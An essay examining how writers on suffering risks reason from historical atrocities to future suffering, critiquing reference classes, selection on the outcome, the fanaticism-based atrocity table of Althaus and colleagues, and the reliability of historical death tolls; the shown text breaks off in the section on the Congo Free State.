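# Inferring Future Suffering Risks from Historical Atrocities: Where the Reasoning Goes Wrong

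## What the inference from past atrocities to future suffering involves

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a possible future outcome with severe suffering on a scale that Earth has never seen. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, set the threshold at suffering "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". The Center on Long-Term Risk and the Center for Reducing Suffering focus explicitly on preventing such outcomes. Their writers have no example of one to examine, so they draw on the record of atrocities, meaning the large-scale, deliberate killing, torture, enslavement or persecution of people. They often cite slavery, genocide and totalitarian terror as evidence about what the future could hold.

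An earlier definition, from a 2016 essay by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, refers to suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means relative to expected future suffering. *S-risk FAQ* (Baumann, 2017) gives both definitions, which can lead to different conclusions about what counts as an s-risk. Under the 2016 wording, someone who expects little future suffering could count a fairly modest disaster as an s-risk. The 2017 wording is easier to use in an argument from history because it makes the comparison with the past.

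### Three kinds of harm

*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) sorts s-risks by how they would come about, and the same categories apply equally well to past harm. Harm is agential when someone wants it, as when the Nazi regime wanted the Jews of Europe dead and built camps to kill them. Harm is incidental when it is a by-product of some other aim. *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (DiGiovanni) gives the example of slavery, since slaveholders mostly wanted labour and gave little moral weight to the people they enslaved. Harm is natural when no agent causes it, as when wild animals starve or fall ill.

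These categories cut across the definition of an atrocity. Enslaving people is a deliberate act, so slavery is an atrocity, yet on DiGiovanni's account most of the suffering in it was incidental (corporal punishment is his exception). Some cases are hard to place. Baumann classifies gladiator fights as incidental harm because the spectators wanted entertainment, while Sotala and Gloor discuss them alongside sadism. The disagreement matters for forecasting because a victimless substitute might satisfy people like the Romans if they wanted a spectacle, as violent films and video games seem to do now, but not if they wanted real victims.

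### How writers on s-risks have used history

Althaus and Gloor's 2016 essay argued, in Baumann's (2017) summary, that the future contains more suffering than people commonly assume. Nick Bostrom had suggested in 2003 that a civilisation able to colonise space on a massive scale could probably also make its inhabitants' lives worth living, and one might add that nobody wants things to go badly for its own sake. Against this optimism, Sotala and Gloor argued from historical cases that people often have the means to do good but use them for other ends. Better seafaring made the transatlantic slave trade possible, and slavers shipped close to 12 million Africans into slavery. Sotala and Gloor also cited Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that tortured members for dissent or "impure thoughts", as an organised group that seems to have let sadists act freely.

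Baumann's introduction gives three reasons to take s-risks seriously: they could arise in many unrelated ways, each assumption behind them is plausible on its own, and there is historical precedent. His precedent is factory farming, from which he concludes that technological capacity plus indifference is enough for vast suffering. Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), the text of a talk by Max Daniel, similarly argues that most wars cause severe suffering without anyone's evil intent. That reading is contestable, and Baumann's typology puts war among the agential risks because fighting feeds hatred and revenge.

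Later authors relied more on cases of deliberate cruelty. DiGiovanni says that most ways someone might deliberately cause an s-risk have precedent. He reasons that because the wish to make wrongdoers suffer recurs throughout history, it is probably not a fluke and may well persist. Althaus, in *David Althaus's Shortform*, uses concentration camps and the Gulag to illustrate what people who demonise an outgroup might do with future technology. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026), the latest major use of the inference, adds a count to such illustrations, attributing eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800 in large part to fanatical ideology. A count supports a stronger sort of claim than an anecdote does, but it depends on more assumptions being correct.

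### The inference in four steps

Most of these authors state the inference in a sentence or two. Written out, it has four steps, and DiGiovanni's remarks on slavery can fill them in:

1. Collect cases. Slavery existed in Rome, in the Atlantic colonies and in many other places.
2. Find a pattern. Owners kept people in misery where coerced labour was a cheap way to get something they wanted.
3. Identify the cause behind the pattern. Say it was demand for cheap work, together with a lack of moral concern for those who did it.
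4. Argue that the cause will operate under future conditions. A civilisation spread across galaxies would need enormous amounts of computation. Digital minds might do that work, and the people or machines in charge might care as little about them as slaveholders did about slaves.

Any one of these can fail while the others hold.

Collecting the cases goes wrong when the list is unrepresentative or rests on too little research. *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (Williams, 2015) makes the most explicit induction of this type in the philosophical literature on s-risks and related topics. Williams argues that nearly every other society has been guilty of a moral catastrophe, so ours probably is too. He uses the term more broadly than "atrocity", to mean serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of society are responsible, though they may not know they are doing wrong.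 His premise is a sweeping claim about world history, and he acknowledges that he is not a historian and that part of it is his own impression. He may well be right. But an argument from slavery that lists only slave societies leaves out the places where people wanted cheap labour and did not enslave anyone to get it, and more research on slave societies cannot fill that gap.

Even if the cases are sound, the pattern drawn from them can still be wrong. Williams observes that the Romans congratulated themselves on having abolished human sacrifice while they went on crucifying people and keeping slaves. He takes this as another example of a society blind to its own wrongs. The facts also fit a pattern of societies correcting their wrongs, from which a reader could predict that the remaining ones will be corrected too. Williams allows that his induction could break down for some lucky generation,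 though he thinks it naïve to suppose that the lucky generation is ours.

The causes of past atrocities are harder still to establish. West (2017), as reported by Sotala and Gloor, argues that people are generally "not evil, just lazy" and are cruel when cruelty is the easiest way to get what they want. On this view, industrial machinery reduced the demand for forced labour by doing the work better, and further gains in efficiency could end other cruelties. Someone who blames contempt for the victims would instead expect that contempt to lead to new cruelties. *The possibility of an ongoing moral catastrophe*, an online essay with nearly the same title as Williams's article, attributes most past atrocities to a moral circle that was too small, so that people gave no weight to the interests of those outside it. The 2026 essay attributes atrocities to fanaticism. One reader objected in the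 comments that the Mongol conquests and Western colonialism, which he considered the biggest atrocities of all, came from an imbalance of power. A reply pointed out that the United States had an extreme advantage in power from about 1990 to 2015, a period with few wars between states. The two sides mostly agree about what happened but disagree about whether to prevent a repetition by spreading power out or by keeping fanatics away from it.

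The step from past to future can fail even if every step before it is correct. DiGiovanni notes that if digital minds that work without suffering turn out to be very easy to design, an s-risk from this source is unlikely by default, but if they are hard to design, some agents may not bother. We can't learn how hard it will be from Roman or American slavery, because slaveholders never had the option of using workers who could not feel pain.

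If a step in the inference fails, the conclusion is unsupported but could still be true. For example, digital minds might suffer in great numbers for reasons unrelated to slavery.

### Possibility, frequency and cause

Someone who cites an atrocity as evidence might be claiming that such atrocities can happen, that they happen at a certain rate, or that they happen for a certain reason. These claims need very different amounts of evidence.

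One well-documented case is enough to show that something is possible. If someone says that a modern, literate, industrial state would never organise the murder of millions, the Holocaust proves them wrong, and it would do so even if it were the only genocide on record. It doesn't matter how anyone chose the case or what caused it, so the historical record is strongest as evidence of what is possible.

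Estimating how often something happens requires counting both the times it happened and the times it could have happened. An engineer who wants to know the chance that a pump will fail this year looks up how pumps of the same model have done. Those pumps are her reference class, the set of past cases from which she calculates a rate. If 20 out of 1,000 failed within a year, the base rate (how often the outcome occurred in the reference class) is 2 percent. If her only records come from a repair shop, nearly every pump in them has failed, and her rate will be far too high. This error is selection bias, which arises when the cases someone examines differ systematically from the ones they leave out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk gives the failure rates of technical components as a typical example of probabilities that one can treat as known, because they are based on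 extensive, well-documented experience.

The rate of genocide depends on the unit counted, which could be a state, a government, a war or a year in the life of a country. Forecasters accept this ambiguity. According to *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, a post from the blog Bounded Regret, most competitive forecasters start from historical reference classes because the alternative is usually a story, and stories tend to be too specific to be probable and to oversimplify causes. A rough base rate is a reasonable starting point for estimating the risk of another genocide.

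Fanaticism was present in most of the worst atrocities, which suggests that it may be a cause. To judge whether it is, one would also want to know how often fanatical movements took power and killed comparatively few people, and how often mass killing occurred without such movements.

S-risks have no base rate. By definition, an s-risk must exceed all the suffering that has occurred on Earth so far, so no past event could have been one. Baumann applies the same rule to animal agriculture, which he says would need to be several orders of magnitude larger to qualify. Rozas (2023), in *Review of the book*, reports that Baumann's book *Avoiding the Worst* (2022) likewise defines s-risks as involving suffering "on an unprecedented scale". An s-risk could be far larger than any past atrocity. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star might support $10^{25}$ minds. If one in a trillion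 of those minds lived in torment, there would be ten trillion victims, or roughly 800,000 for every African whom slavers shipped across the Atlantic. The estimate is speculative, but the definition requires suffering of that general order.

"It has never happened" is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds. The conditions that s-risk researchers mostly worry about, such as space settlement or large populations of digital minds, have never existed on Earth, so there are no past cases from which to estimate how often they lead to s-risks. DiGiovanni lists the lack of direct evidence among the general reasons to expect s-risks to be very improbable, and it is fair to demand that anyone who claims suffering could grow that large explain how. The record of atrocities supplies part of the explanation, because it shows that people can be indifferent or cruel enough. The case for the scale of the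 suffering has to rest on arguments about technology and population.

This also explains a seeming contradiction in Baumann's work. He says in his introduction that historical precedents exist, but warns in his typology that some scenarios may have no comparable precedent, so ordinary evidence-based methods do not straightforwardly apply. The two claims are compatible because the precedents are for the mechanism, not the scale.

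### Two ways to misread the past

One error is to project the past too directly, by assuming without evidence that a rate, size or motive will carry over to new conditions. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, makes this error on purpose to show how it works. The death tolls of past terrorist attacks follow a power law, a curve on which each doubling of the toll cuts the probability by about the same factor. Extending the curve to a toll equal to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack will cause human extinction in the next 50 years. The blogger advises readers not to take the number very seriously, because an attack of that size lies so far outside the data. Past bombings and shootings are weak evidence of what a group with an engineered virus could do. The resulting figure is reassuring.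 Direct projection can underestimate a risk as easily as overestimate it, though people tend to associate the error with gloomy predictions of bigger camps and crueller dictators.

The opposite error is to discount the past too readily. In *Beware underestimating the probability of very bad outcomes*, Vinding asks how likely an average German in 1900 would have thought it that Germany would commit atrocities on the scale it reached four decades later. He suspects the answer would have been "very low". Germany in 1900 was a colonial power where antisemitism was widespread, but it was far from the Germany of 1942. Vinding has no survey to support his guess, but he cites the historian Shulamit Volkov, who considers it a central question about the Holocaust why people found the approaching disaster so hard to see. Palladium's *New Optimism Ignores Our Potential for Catastrophe* (2020) gives a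 more general reason for caution. Because history is a single run of events, what actually happened can improve for decades while the range of things that could have happened gets worse, as it plausibly did once states had nuclear weapons.

People judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind, and this habit contributes to both errors. Daniel points out that no example comes to mind for unprecedented events, so people who aren't careful will underestimate how likely they are. Baumann worries instead that if one s-risk is described vividly, readers will take it to be typical.

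Vinding chose Germany as his example because he knew what happened there. The example is good evidence that a country like Germany in 1900 can turn to mass atrocity within four decades. It does not show how often such countries do so, because estimating that would require a reference class of comparable countries, including those that did not.

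## Choosing which events to count

People who assemble a reference class usually start from the atrocities they remember, which depends on more than how many people died. Psychologists call this reliance on what comes easily to mind the availability heuristic. Most English-speaking readers can picture a gladiator fight, but few have heard of the Xin dynasty, which ruled China from 9 to 24 AD while the country fell apart. White (2012), who ranked the deadliest episodes in history, estimates that the Roman games killed 3.5 million people over seven centuries and that 10 million died in the Xin years. He gives 13 million for the An Lushan revolt in eighth-century China, close to his 15 million for the First World War.

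This problem is worse because the remembered cases are not a random sample. Events stay vivid when they are recent, when survivors wrote about them in widely read languages, or when a court tried the killers. Some perpetrators also seek publicity. ISIS fighters filmed themselves burning victims alive and distributed the footage, whereas British officials in India had little reason to publicize a famine. Someone who reasons from memory will probably overestimate the role of fanaticism in history, because fanatics tend to announce what they are doing.

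Researchers can mostly avoid favoring famous events by fixing a rule in advance, such as including every atrocity since 1800 with more than 100,000 deaths. This doesn't make the list much better as evidence about causes, though, because it still has no cases where atrocities didn't happen.

### Cases where no atrocity followed

Social scientists call studying only the cases where an outcome occurred "selecting on the outcome." Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 countries went through comparable crises, that ten of the crises ended in mass killing, and that fanatics governed eight of those ten countries. To tell whether fanaticism mattered, we also need to know who governed the other 40. If fanatics governed 32 of them, then 8 of 40 fanatical governments and 2 of 10 other governments committed mass killings. Both rates are 20 percent, so fanaticism made no difference. If fanatics governed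 only 4 of them, the rates are 67 percent and 5 percent, and fanaticism may have made a large difference. Someone who studies only the ten atrocities can't distinguish these two cases, because fanatics governed eight of the ten countries in both.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (David Althaus et al., February 2026) reports that power-seeking and competition were present in "essentially all atrocities", and fanaticism in eight out of ten. But people seek power in every parliament and most offices, so its presence in more atrocities doesn't make it a better explanation than fanaticism. The case for fanaticism also needs to be checked against places where no atrocity followed.

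In *Making and Unmaking Nations* (2015), the political scientist Scott Straus compares Rwanda and Sudan, where governments committed genocide, with Côte d'Ivoire, Mali and Senegal, where they did not, despite many of the same risk factors. All five countries had armed conflicts, so war alone can't explain the difference. Straus attributes much of it to the stories earlier leaders had told about whom the state belonged to. Where they had said it belonged to one group, later leaders who faced a military threat were more willing to treat another group as the enemy. In Côte d'Ivoire, the first president, Félix Houphouët-Boigny, had promoted a more pluralist idea of the nation, which made this harder to justify.

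Five countries on one continent are too few to estimate a rate, but comparing them can weaken an explanation, which a list of genocides cannot do. Ideas still matter in Straus's account, and the important one is who counts as a member of the nation. A leader can hold a narrow view of this without being a fanatic.

The useful negative cases are countries that an informed observer would have worried about at the time. The absence of genocide in Denmark in the 1990s teaches us very little, because nobody expected one. Althaus and his co-authors name three authoritarian states clearly governed by fanatical ideologies today, Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan, but don't use them as negative cases. None of these regimes has produced an event on the scale of the ten worst since 1800. They are weak counterexamples, because together they have only about 2 percent of the world's population and 0.5 percent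 of its GDP, but they still belong in any count of what fanatical governments do.

### A table of the worst atrocities since 1800

For their atrocity table, Althaus and his co-authors looked for events since 1800 in which intentional mass killing caused more than 100,000 deaths. They found 116, with 266 million deaths in all. The ten largest account for 181 million, or 68 percent. The distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme events make up much of the total, which is why they think we can learn so much from ten events.

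They define ideological fanaticism by three features: absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including brutal violence. They judge it to be among the few most important causes of eight of the ten. The exceptions are the Congo under King Leopold II of Belgium, where the main motive was greed, and the First World War, which they attribute mainly to competition between great powers.

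A separate calculation covers only the events with more than 500,000 deaths, which together killed 253 million people. Fanatical actors were responsible for 174 million of these deaths, or 69 percent. (The 68 percent above is the share of deaths in the ten largest events, whatever their cause.) Non-fanatical actors were responsible for 40 million, or 16 percent. About 39 million deaths are in neither group, and if fanatical actors were responsible for all of them, their share would be 84 percent.

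"Atrocity" has a broader meaning here than usual, since the table includes the First World War, in which soldiers killed enormous numbers of other soldiers. Death totals vary considerably with the definition and the quality of the records. In *Ideology and Mass Killing*, Leader Maynard (2022) estimates that mass killings since 1900 have caused between 80 and 200 million deaths.

The count of eight also depends on how the authors divide events. They enter the Second World War as three events and acknowledge that it could be one. Merging the three would leave six fanatical entries and open two places in the top ten, so the new count would be between six and eight, depending on which events moved up.

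### The 69 percent under other rules

The largest exclusions are famines. Althaus and his co-authors leave out the famines in British India, which killed 25 to 30 million people, because no one engineered the starvation, although colonial rule and laissez-faire economics made the droughts worse. They leave out Mao's Great Leap Forward, which killed around 30 million, because those deaths seem to have been unintended results of delusional farming theories. They keep the Holodomor, the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s, because of evidence that Stalin deliberately made it worse. They also leave out the Atlantic and the Arab or Islamic slave trades, each of which killed over 15 million people, mostly before 1800.

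The first row below gives the figures that Althaus and his co-authors published. The other rows are new calculations from those totals, using 27.5 million for the Indian famines.

| Events counted | All deaths (millions) | Deaths due to fanatical actors (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional killing, as published | 253 | 174 | 69% |
| Plus the Indian famines and the Great Leap Forward, if the latter counts as fanatical | 310.5 | 204 | 66% |
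| Same events, if the Great Leap Forward does not count as fanatical | 310.5 | 174 | 56% |
| Same as the row above, plus 30 million deaths from the two slave trades | 340.5 | 174 | 51% |

In the comments under *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, one of its authors told critics that including famines wouldn't change the picture much, and described the Great Leap Forward as clearly the product of fanatical zeal. On that reading, the share falls by only three points. The reading seems fair, since acting on a dogma can cause unintended deaths. The author also mentioned a Chinese famine of 1907 as a possible addition, which would presumably lower every row except the first.

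The bottom row needs more caution because it extends the period for the two slave trades but for no other events. Most of the slave-trade deaths happened before 1800, so a strict 1800 start would include only a fraction of the 30 million. However, 30 million is a minimum for the two trades over their whole history. Adding these deaths and also counting the Great Leap Forward as fanatical gives 60 percent.

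The table also treats hunger and disease inconsistently. For the Taiping Rebellion, the Dungan Revolt (both in nineteenth-century China) and Leopold's Congo, it includes people who died of hunger or disease, because the records are too poor to separate them from people killed by soldiers. The authors estimate that direct violence caused only about half the deaths in the two Chinese wars. This inconsistency matters little to the result. The Taiping Rebellion killed more than 20 million people, and removing 10 million from both totals lowers the share from 69 to about 67 percent.

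### Start dates and population

The table's results depend heavily on its start year, 1800. An earlier start would add the conquest of the Americas, to which White attributes 15 million deaths, as well as the Mongol conquests (30 to 70 million), the wars that replaced the Yuan dynasty with the Ming (30 million), and the Qing conquest of the Ming (25 million). The last three estimates come from a wiki page, Fandom's *List of wars and anthropogenic disasters by death toll*, so they are little more than order-of-magnitude guides. If we add all four events and the two slave trades to the original 253 million and treat none of them as fanatical, the fanatical share drops to about 45 percent. Even this calculation favors the critics in one way, because it adds several wars of conquest but none of Europe's wars of religion.

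Starting the count in 1800 is reasonable because the records are better and modern states resemble future ones more than Mongol armies do. But anyone who starts there is predicting that the future will look more like the age of mass ideologies than the age of empires, and people who worry about conquest would dispute that.

Scaling death tolls by world population matters less, if the start date stays the same. World population grew from about 1 billion in 1800 to about 3.7 billion in the 1970s, so scaling changes the ratio between any two events in the table by at most a factor of 3.7. Althaus and his co-authors calculate that the Taiping Rebellion's death toll would be about 150 million at today's population. The Napoleonic Wars, with about 6 million deaths, would most likely enter the top ten. Ordinary rivalry between powers drove those wars, so the number of fanatical entries would then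 fall from eight to seven.

If the count starts earlier in history, scaling deaths by world population changes the ranking. Fandom gives the Mongol conquests as 17.1 percent of world population and the Second World War as 1.7 to 3.1 percent. The Mongol figure fits only the upper estimate of 70 million deaths. At 30 million, it would be about 7 percent, still more than twice the highest figure for the Second World War.

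Absolute numbers measure how many people an atrocity hurt. The share of the population hurt is usually a better basis for projecting to a much larger future population, because the absolute toll of an old atrocity partly reflects how small the population was at the time.

### Whether only intended deaths should count

Althaus and his co-authors leave out famines because they want to predict future harm, and they argue that intentional deaths are better evidence of terminal preferences, meaning what people want for its own sake, than other deaths are. If they had counted every death since 1800, deaths from old age, infection and hunger would have far outnumbered the rest, and we can learn little from those deaths about what anyone wanted. They compare this with the law, which treats murder as worse than manslaughter partly because a killer who meant to kill is more likely to do harm again.

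They next argue that deaths from infection and starvation have fallen dramatically since 1800 because people learned how to prevent them. If technology keeps improving in this way, a civilisation will eventually control its surroundings so well that what happens in it depends mostly on the values of whoever holds power. Ignorance of how to help people would then no longer cause suffering, and much of the suffering that remained would exist because someone powerful wanted it. Past intentional killing is the closest evidence we have about such people.

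In a comment on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum estimated that the suffering of wild animals is already between $10^{3}$ and $10^{15}$ times worse than any ideological atrocity has been. The reader asked why a wish to kill outsiders should then shape the far future more than a wish to preserve wild nature for its beauty. An author replied that people who love wilderness don't value the suffering in it. They might accept a way to keep the ecosystems and remove the pain, especially if someone offered them enough in return, while fanatics would refuse any such trade.

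This answer works for the people it describes, but intentional killing is a loose test for wanting harm for its own sake. Leopold's forces cut off workers' hands as punishment, in a colony run for profit. They would presumably not have mutilated anyone if the colony could have made as much profit without it. The generals of the First World War wanted to win. Both events pass the test although the killing was largely a means to something else, and Althaus and his co-authors acknowledge in a note that their count probably includes some incidental harm.

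The test also excludes evidence about indifference. In the same exchange, the author called unintentional mass death "terrible, but solvable". The Indian famines fit that claim poorly, because on the authors' own account colonialism and economic doctrine made them worse. Better technology prevents a famine only if the people who control it care enough to use it. The comparison between slavery and digital minds raises the same worry about indifference, which a count of intentional killings doesn't measure. Someone estimating the risk from people who desire suffering has a reason to leave the famines out, but an estimate of s-risks as a whole should include them.

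The author describes a private message in which another critic called the whole procedure circular because it filters for intentional deaths and then finds fanaticism. The author replied that people also kill intentionally for resources, strategy or personal glory, and that the table includes two non-fanatical events. This reply at least shows that the result isn't true by definition, since the count could have come out differently.

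A smaller circularity remains in the definition of fanaticism. One of its three features is willingness to use any means, including brutal violence, so a regime that kills millions meets one of the conditions for being fanatical. For several leaders, the authors avoid this problem by judging fanaticism from evidence that predates the killing. Hitler published *Mein Kampf* in 1925, eight years before he took power, and Lenin called for "a desperate, bloody war of extermination" in 1906. The table would be stronger if every entry included such evidence.

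### Conquest, colonialism and Indonesia

Some readers objected to the causal explanation rather than the counting. In the comments on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, the reader who blamed conquest on an imbalance of power imagined a magic wand that abolishes fanaticism. The reader argued that it would prevent the next Hitler but not the next Genghis Khan, since the Mongols simply wanted an empire and didn't think their enemies were evil. An author replied that a wand that might have prevented or softened eight of the ten worst recent atrocities would be fairly useful. The author also quoted a footnote according to which Genghis Khan came to believe that the god Tengri had given him a great destiny, and treated anyone who denied his right to rule the world as an enemy.

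The critic found this weak because the early Mongol Empire tolerated many religions. He or she compared ideology to a little man riding an elephant that would trample just as many people without him. The critic also argued that the Chinese rebels had real grievances, that Germany's resentment after 1918 might have led to a war anyway, and that ideology is to blame mainly for self-destructive episodes such as Stalin's Great Purge. The author agreed that ideology is never the only cause, but argued that the Holocaust, the Great Purge and the Cultural Revolution plausibly would not have happened without it.

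Eswaran (2021), in *Isolating the Roles of Religion, Ethnicity, and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities*, models atrocities as attempts to acquire territory, with identity adding to the motive. In data from 1800 to 2020, he finds that religion, ethnicity and political ideology are all associated with mass atrocities, religion more strongly than ethnicity. These associations don't establish how many victims there would have been if territory were the only motive, but they do count against the idea that identity plays no causal role.

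The Mongol conquests fall outside a claim about the period since 1800, but they are a counterexample to any version that covers all of history, unless belief in a divine mandate is enough to make a conqueror a fanatic. By that standard, a great many kings and emperors were fanatics, and the word would no longer distinguish dangerous rulers from ordinary ones.

The table leaves out most of the people who died under Western colonialism, the same critic's other example. The date rule excludes the conquest of the Americas and most of the Atlantic slave trade, and the rule about intention excludes the Indian famines. These events account for more than 55 million deaths, compared with the 10 million that White gives for Leopold's Congo, which the table does include. Each rule has a purpose unrelated to colonialism, but because of their combined effect, a reader who looks only at the table will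 underestimate how many people died because others wanted land, labour or revenue.

The anti-communist purges in Indonesia in 1965–66 present a different difficulty. In the discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a Chinese-Indonesian doctoral student in sociology pointed out that the purges killed between 500,000 and 1 million people, and that Western powers that claimed to stand for liberal democracy encouraged them and provided intelligence. An author agreed that this was among the worst atrocities of the century and that the United States shared responsibility, but attributed it to "fanatical anti-communism" and called it a failure of liberal democracies to follow their own principles. Another reader considered this a "no true Scotsman" argument, which excuses a doctrine by disowning whoever disgraces it, as Marxists do with Stalin.

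The author replied that the two cases differ in structure. American agencies had to hide what they were doing from Congress and the public, and the government later declassified the documents, whereas terror was a foreseeable result of Marxism-Leninism because concentrating power in one party and suppressing class enemies were central to it. This is a reasonable defence of liberal institutions, but not of the coding. Indonesia hardly affects the total, since even 1 million deaths would be 0.4 percent of the 253 million, but it shows how broadly the label can be applied. The main categories are totalitarian communism, fascist ethno-nationalism and religious fundamentalism, and Cold War anti-communism doesn't clearly fit any of them. Leader Maynard explains genocides and other mass killings through what his subtitle calls "radicalized security politics", which would cover killers who sincerely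 believed they were stopping a communist takeover, whether or not they were fanatics.

How many of the ten worst atrocities count as fanatical then depends on how large a role fanaticism has to play. If any contribution is enough, all ten count, because Althaus and his co-authors see colonial racism as a factor in the Congo and fervent nationalism as a factor in the First World War. If fanaticism has to be one of a few main causes, eight count. If it has to be the most important cause, they name only the Holocaust and the Cultural Revolution as especially plausible examples. Eight is a sensible middle figure, but anyone who quotes it should say which standard it uses.

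The claim that fanatical movements played a substantial part in the events responsible for most deaths from deliberate mass violence since 1800 still holds when the famines are added. The authors' fallback argument is weaker than they suggest. They say that the Second World War, Mao's China, Stalin's Soviet Union and the Taiping Rebellion together almost certainly killed over 100 million people, and that these alone would be a clear majority. But 100 million is 55 percent of the deaths in the top ten events and only 38 percent of the full 266 million, so a majority of the full total depends on the higher estimates or on the smaller events.

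The table doesn't support two stronger claims. We can't use it to estimate how likely a fanatical movement is to commit mass murder, because it leaves out the movements that didn't. Nor can we use it to estimate how many of the 174 million would have lived if the same wars had broken out between pragmatists. The author who replied to critics seemed fairly unconcerned about this, and said that fanaticism would be worrying even if it had caused only a few atrocities. The essay gives its main reasons for concern elsewhere, including a survey on attitudes to eternal punishment.

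### Deaths as a measure of suffering

Even a perfect count of deaths would not measure suffering. Althaus and his co-authors acknowledge this, but they use deaths because deaths are easier to measure than changes in the length and quality of people's lives, particularly in periods with poor records. They also argue that deaths correlate with torture, oppression and deprivation.

The authors use North Korea to show how loose the correlation can be. They attribute "only" a few hundred thousand deaths in recent decades to the regime. Yet nearly half of the country's 26 million inhabitants are malnourished, and the regime punishes dissent with forced labour, torture and summary executions in a network of prison camps. South Koreans are more than 20 times wealthier and far freer. Because the two countries split in the mid-twentieth century, the comparison is close to a natural experiment, although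 it can't separate the effect of the ideology from that of the institutions. The authors respond that Kim Il Sung's ideology played a crucial part in creating the institutions.

A toll of a few hundred thousand would put North Korea below the 500,000 cutoff, so the suffering of its whole population would not count toward the 69 percent. Estimates differ. *Death by Government* (Rummel, 1994) lists 1,663,000 murders there, with a question mark, but it covers only the years up to 1987, so the two figures needn't conflict. Still, a change in the death toll could move North Korea across the cutoff without any change in how its people live.

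Ranking by deaths favours massacres and battles over slavery, prisons and police states. Stalin's secret police tortured hundreds of thousands of people until they confessed to imaginary treason, and then shot them. The toll records the shootings. A person who spent forty years enslaved on a plantation and died of old age does not appear in it at all. The authors note that torture is plausibly the most relevant form of harm for s-risks, and someone who wanted to make others suffer would have a reason to keep them alive. The measure may therefore be at its worst for the cases that matter most to an s-risk researcher. (The table also leaves out animals, including those in factory farms.)

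A better list would keep the deaths and add a rough estimate of how many people lived in captivity, torture or terror, and for how long. For North Korea, even a crude estimate would include up to 260 million person-years lived under the regime every decade, whereas the death toll is a few hundred thousand people over several decades.

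## Checking how the historical record was made

Most of the death tolls that writers on s-risks cite are historians' estimates from incomplete records, and the gaps in those records follow patterns. The evidence usually comes first from survivors, perpetrators' files and outside observers, and later from courts and historians. Any of these sources can make a toll too low or too high.

### From the killing to the archive

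Survivors often know the most about an atrocity, but the more complete the killing, the fewer of them there are to testify. German forces murdered more than 430,000 Jews at the Belzec camp in occupied Poland. A handful of prisoners outlived the war, and only one, Rudolf Reder, wrote a memoir of the camp. Survivors may also keep quiet. Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sulmont (2019), in *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict*, note that wartime witnesses have good reason to fear retaliation, and that death registers, newspapers and churches stop working properly at the same time. People who do talk leave things out. In *Population mortality before and during the COVID-19 epidemic in two Sudanese settings*, a survey of deaths in general, informants under-reported the deaths of children and remembered less as time passed.

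If the victims had no writing, almost everything we know about them comes from the people who conquered them. Estimates of how many Taíno lived on Hispaniola when Columbus arrived range from under 100,000 to several million, so the number who died under Spanish rule is just as uncertain.

Perpetrators' files can fill some of these gaps. In January 1943 British codebreakers intercepted a German telegram giving the number of Jews whom the SS had brought to four camps by the end of 1942, including 434,508 to Belzec. Historians noticed it only in 2000. The telegram gives 71,355 for Treblinka, but the four figures add up to its stated total of 1,274,166 only if the Treblinka figure is 713,555, so someone had dropped a digit.

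Many perpetrators destroy such files. In 1908, shortly before Belgium took over the Congo Free State from King Leopold II, his staff spent eight days burning the state's records. Other perpetrators exaggerate their killings, because the next city may surrender if it fears a slaughter. The Persian historian Juvayni, who worked for the Mongols, reported 1.3 million dead at Merv in 1221, far more people than modern historians think the city could have held.

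Outside observers record what happens near them. In May 1904 the missionary Alice Seeley Harris took one of the best-known photographs of Leopold's Congo, which shows a father looking at his murdered daughter's hand and foot. She could take it because he had walked to the neighbouring village, where she was staying. There were no missionaries near most of the killing. Wartime observers may also be propagandists. In 1917 British newspapers falsely claimed that Germany was boiling down its soldiers' corpses for fat, and the story probably made some readers slower to believe the first reports of the death camps 25 years later.

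Courts and historians come last and depend on the evidence that survives. Prosecutors need proof of particular crimes by particular defendants, so they tend to choose the best-documented killings. Historians have to wait for archives to open. Soviet files that became available around 1991 listed about 800,000 executions and 1.6 million deaths in camps and labour colonies under Stalin, far below some Cold War estimates. But those files are incomplete, partly because camp commanders released dying prisoners, whose deaths were then not counted as camp deaths.

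### The An Lushan rebellion

The general An Lushan rebelled against China's Tang dynasty in 755, and the war lasted until 763. Lists of atrocities often give its death toll as 36 million. Steven Pinker used that number in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) and scaled it to the population of the twentieth century. By that measure, the rebellion was the worst atrocity in history.

Later writers arrived at the figure of 36 million deaths by subtracting the roughly 17 million people Tang officials registered in 764 from the roughly 53 million they registered in 755. The difference equals the number of deaths only if officials registered people equally well both times, and they clearly did not. By 764 the government had lost much of the north-east to military governors who kept their own tax rolls, and many people had fled south. Registration also meant taxes and labour service, so families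 had reason to stay off the new lists.

Officials listed 8.9 million households in 755 and 2.9 million in 764, but the average household shrank only from 5.9 people to 5.8. If two-thirds of the population had died, many surviving households should have lost members. Whole households disappeared from the registers instead, which suggests that the government had stopped registering entire districts. This evidence is not conclusive, because survivors may have moved in together and kept the average steady. The later population also makes a death toll of 36 million hard to believe. One modern estimate for the ninth century is 80 million. To reach that from 17 million, even by the year 900, the population would have had to grow by more than 1 percent a year for over a century, which is very fast for a farming society without modern medicine.

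The war still killed a great many people, through famine as well as fighting. White's figure of 13 million is more cautious, but no independent count exists to check it against. Scaling old atrocities by population also scales the error in their death tolls. If the world had about 220 million people at the time, 36 million deaths would be 16 percent of them and 13 million would be 6 percent.

### The Congo Free State

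The Congo doesn't even have an initial census to compare later counts with. Estimates of how far the population fell under Leopold's rule, from 1885 to 1908, range from 1.2 million to 10 million. The highest estimate relies on a Belgian commission's conclusion in 1919 that the population had halved since colonisation began. A count in the 1920s found about 10 million people, which would mean that another 10 million were missing.

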